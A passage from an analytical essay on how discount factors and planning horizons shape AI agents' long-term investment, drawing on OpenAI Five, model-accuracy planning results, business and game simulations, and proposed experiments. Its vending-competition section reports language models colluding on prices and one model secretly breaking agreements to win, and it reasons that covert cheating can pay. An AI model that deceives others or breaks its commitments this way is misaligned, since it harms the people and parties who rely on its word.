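horizon = 0.133 seconds / (1−γ).

This is the 1/(1−γ) measure in seconds instead of steps. The half-life, after which a reward counts half as much, is about 0.69 times as long. The table applies the formula to horizons in the range OpenAI used and also shows the weight each gives to a reward ten minutes away.

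| Horizon | γ | Half-life | Weight of a reward ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 42 seconds | 0.00005 |
| 3 minutes | 0.9993 | 2.1 minutes | 0.04 |
| 6 minutes | 0.9996 | 4.2 minutes | 0.19 |
| 12 minutes | 0.9998 | 8.3 minutes | 0.43 |
| 14 minutes | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.49 |

Over ten months of training, the developers raised the horizon from 60 seconds to 14 minutes. To test the effect of a longer horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with several horizons, including the original one. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the starting agent, up to the longest values tested, between 6 and 12 minutes, but the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

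They started from a skilled agent because they expected long-term planning only in agents that already play well. A hero that can't survive a fight gains little from a plan that depends on winning one ten minutes later.

Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch and never raised its horizon above 6 minutes. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. They conclude that raising OpenAI Five's horizon from 6 to 14 minutes had not mattered in the end, although Rerun also benefited from training in a finished environment, while OpenAI Five's had changed frequently.

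### What changed in play

Early in training, OpenAI Five favored large group fights over collecting resources for later. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45. Later it gathered gold when it was behind and concentrated resources on its strongest heroes. A higher γ may have caused this apparent shift from seizing to building, but the agent's skill, the size of its network and the rules for sharing reward within the team also changed during those months. The controlled horizon experiment measured win rates, not styles of play, so it can't show whether γ caused the change.

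According to other descriptions of the system, however, patience made the agents take more territory and collect less gold. In a mid-project announcement, when γ had risen from 0.998 to 0.9997, OpenAI (2018) observed that the agents gave up gold from farming to attack towers and control the map, and took this as a sign that they were optimizing over a long horizon. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) likewise describes the final γ as favoring towers and victory over the short-term gains of farming and kills.

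The two accounts are compatible because farming is both an investment and a source of immediate reward. Gold buys equipment that helps later, but the developers also rewarded agents directly for collecting it. An agent with a 60-second horizon therefore had an incentive to farm even if it did not account for later purchases, which a scripted program made. The designers supplied the foresight, as MONA's overseer does. An earlier OpenAI system for one-on-one games learned about ten times more slowly and reached a lower level when it was rewarded only for winning, without such rewards.

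The experiments also give some separate evidence about foresight. Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict the winner from the agent's internal state, and found that even a weak version of Rerun from early in training could partly recognize situations that lead to victory. This doesn't show that the weak version had learned how to reach those situations, or that it could predict the effect of an extra minute of farming.

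Of the cases here, the horizon experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of how much an agent values later reward, because the developers changed γ and kept the starting agent the same. But as in the ALFWorld and WebShop experiments, the change may simply have made it easier for training to credit early actions for later rewards, which would improve the agent's foresight rather than its patience.

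### When a short horizon is the better choice

A long horizon helps only if the agent's predictions are accurate enough. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) analyze an agent that plans with a model of the world estimated from limited data. They find that if the model is poor, the agent can get better results by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used to evaluate those results.

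Suppose the mining robot's true discount factor is 0.95 and it can choose from ten drill designs, each of which takes ten steps to build and multiplies output by 1.5. None is worth building, since 1.5 × 0.95^10 is about 0.90 and digging by hand is worth 1. But the robot's estimate of each multiple is independently 20% too high or 20% too low, with equal probability, so it is almost certain (99.9%) to overestimate at least one. It expects that drill to multiply output by 1.8. Since 1.8 × 0.95^10 is about 1.08, the robot builds the drill and ends up worse off than if it had dug by hand.

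If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.94, the same overestimated drill is worth only 0.97, so the robot keeps digging, which is the better choice under its true discount factor of 0.95. But it will now also reject drills that really multiply output by between 1.67 and 1.86, which it should build. If its estimates were accurate, planning at 0.94 could only make its choices worse.

Jiang and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting, where a flexible statistical model fits the noise in its data. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal depending on how the world works, so errors in the agent's model of the world are more likely to make a bad policy look best. At γ = 0, an agent that knows its immediate rewards can't be misled by errors about later states, but it also can't plan ahead. The best planning horizon is between these extremes and gets longer as the agent collects more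 data.

An experiment in *HaM-World* (2026) found a similar trade-off for lookahead. The agent uses a learned model and receding-horizon control, which means it plans afresh at every step. The researchers varied only the number of steps in the plan and kept the trained model fixed. In each of the four test tasks, the best number was between 6 and 14. At 20 steps, performance was still better than with the usual six-step plan in one task, but 9% to 86% worse in the other three. Errors in the model build up over a longer plan. The planner also tried a fixed number of candidates, which may have made good long sequences harder to find, so some of the loss may not be due to the model.

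An agent with a poor model can therefore be right not to invest, even if it cares about the future. Making it more patient would worsen its results. It needs better predictions, and as these improve, it should take on longer projects without any change in what it values.

### A year of competing vending machines

In Factorio without enemies, an agent has no one to take resources from. In a business simulation, it can reinvest its income or try to take its rivals' customers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model chooses stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers by email and deals with late deliveries and dishonest offers. Its score is averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The model starts with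 $500, pays a $2 daily fee and is judged by its final bank balance.

An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so it has to invest in stock. It should also stop buying in time, because drinks still in the machine on the last day don't count toward the bank balance, and money spent on a delivery that arrives too late to sell is lost. As in Factorio, the score has a deadline and no discounting.

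In a competitive version of a vending machine simulation in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same busy street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they soon began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It had broken 11 agreements, far more than the others, while secretly lowering its prices, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

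Even a far-sighted agent may have reason to undercut a rival after promising not to. If undercutting brings in an extra $20 on the first day but costs $5 on every later day, once the rivals respond, an agent that doesn't discount should keep the agreement until fewer than four days would follow the breach. If the rivals never notice, or would have cheated anyway, it should break the agreement at once, however patient it is. Secrecy lowers the cost of cheating for patient and impatient agents alike. The broken agreements also may not explain the result, because the models may have differed in how well they ran a business.

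Claude Opus 5's balance shows that it could keep buying and selling profitably for a simulated year, whatever it did to its rivals. A low balance would have been harder to interpret, because it could have resulted from spending too little on stock, misjudging demand or losing track of orders.

### Taking a ship instead of building one

The colony game RimWorld offers a more direct choice between building and capture, because a player can finish it either by researching and building a spaceship or by crossing the planet to an abandoned one. *AIが独力でSF開拓シム『RimWorld』をクリア！？* (焦生肉, 2026), an article on a Japanese games site, describes a run in which an AI model was told to make every decision itself and finish the game. The model could search the web and wrote its own strategy guide.

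OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the abandoned ship. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть GPT-6 Astra самостоятельно прошла RimWorld в режиме с 1 жизнью* describes the preparation. The model set up rice farms and stone defenses, increased its colony from three people to seven by rescuing the wounded and recruiting prisoners, tamed pack animals, and made warm clothing and hundreds of meals for the journey. At the ship it repaired 30 damaged parts and built a granite wall with traps and gun turrets. It then held off attackers for 14 days while the reactor started up, and all seven colonists escaped. The run took about 15 hours of play, and a person had to step in once, when an automatic safety check halted the game over a fire at the abandoned base.

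The model built up its colony so that it could take something valuable, the reverse of the earlier mining robot, which dug ore to pay for its drill. Skipping the research fit the model's goal, which was to finish, because a player who has left the planet has no more use for technology. A model scored on running its colony for another hundred years might have chosen differently. This was a single run, and the web pages the model read may have recommended the journey, so the choice is weak evidence of what the model values.

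In another game, the same model made a long investment and then lost it. During a 141-hour test in Minecraft by the company Vals AI, GPT-6 Astra got further than any AI system before it. It stored its best equipment in a chest, but an exploding monster destroyed the chest and the bed that marked where the character would restart. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, it then did almost nothing but grow potatoes for several hours. Because the model had already been able to plan for and collect such equipment once, a sudden loss of interest in later rewards seems plausible, but its behavior would look the same if it had lost track of its earlier plan or was stocking up on food before a new attempt.

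### Tests that would separate the explanations

The best direct evidence on whether agents can carry out long plans comes from outside games. According to Faisal's account of recent measurements, models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Estimates at this length are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Still, models with this ability should be able to complete a modest research project in Factorio. If a model doesn't start one, lack of skill becomes a less likely explanation, though METR's tasks come with a stated goal, whereas a model in open play has to set its own.

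A few changes to the open-play task could distinguish the remaining possibilities. Suppose a model never researches electric drills, even though they would recover the resources put into them well before the task ends. The table shows how the model should respond to each change if it has only one of the three problems.

| Change to the task | Gives later output little weight | Doesn't foresee the benefit | Can't carry out the plan |
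|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model how much the drills will add to its final score | Still ignores research | Starts research | Tries and fails |
| Offer a single command that completes the research at its normal cost | Doesn't use it | Doesn't use it | Uses it |
| Announce a bonus, paid as soon as the research is done, equal to the expected gain | Starts research | Starts research | Tries and fails |

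Only the first change distinguishes a model that doesn't value later output from one that doesn't foresee it, but telling a model that drills will raise its score may also work as a hint that the experimenters want drills. To check for this, researchers could give the same information near the end of a run, when new drills would no longer produce enough to make up for the resources used to build them. A model weighing that tradeoff should then build none, while one following a hint would build them anyway.

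A model may also have several of these problems at once, as the weaker models of 2025 probably did. No single change would then make it invest, so researchers would have to combine changes, for example by giving it both the information and the single command. If it still kept making wooden chests with thousands of steps left, the most likely explanation would be that it gives little weight to later output.
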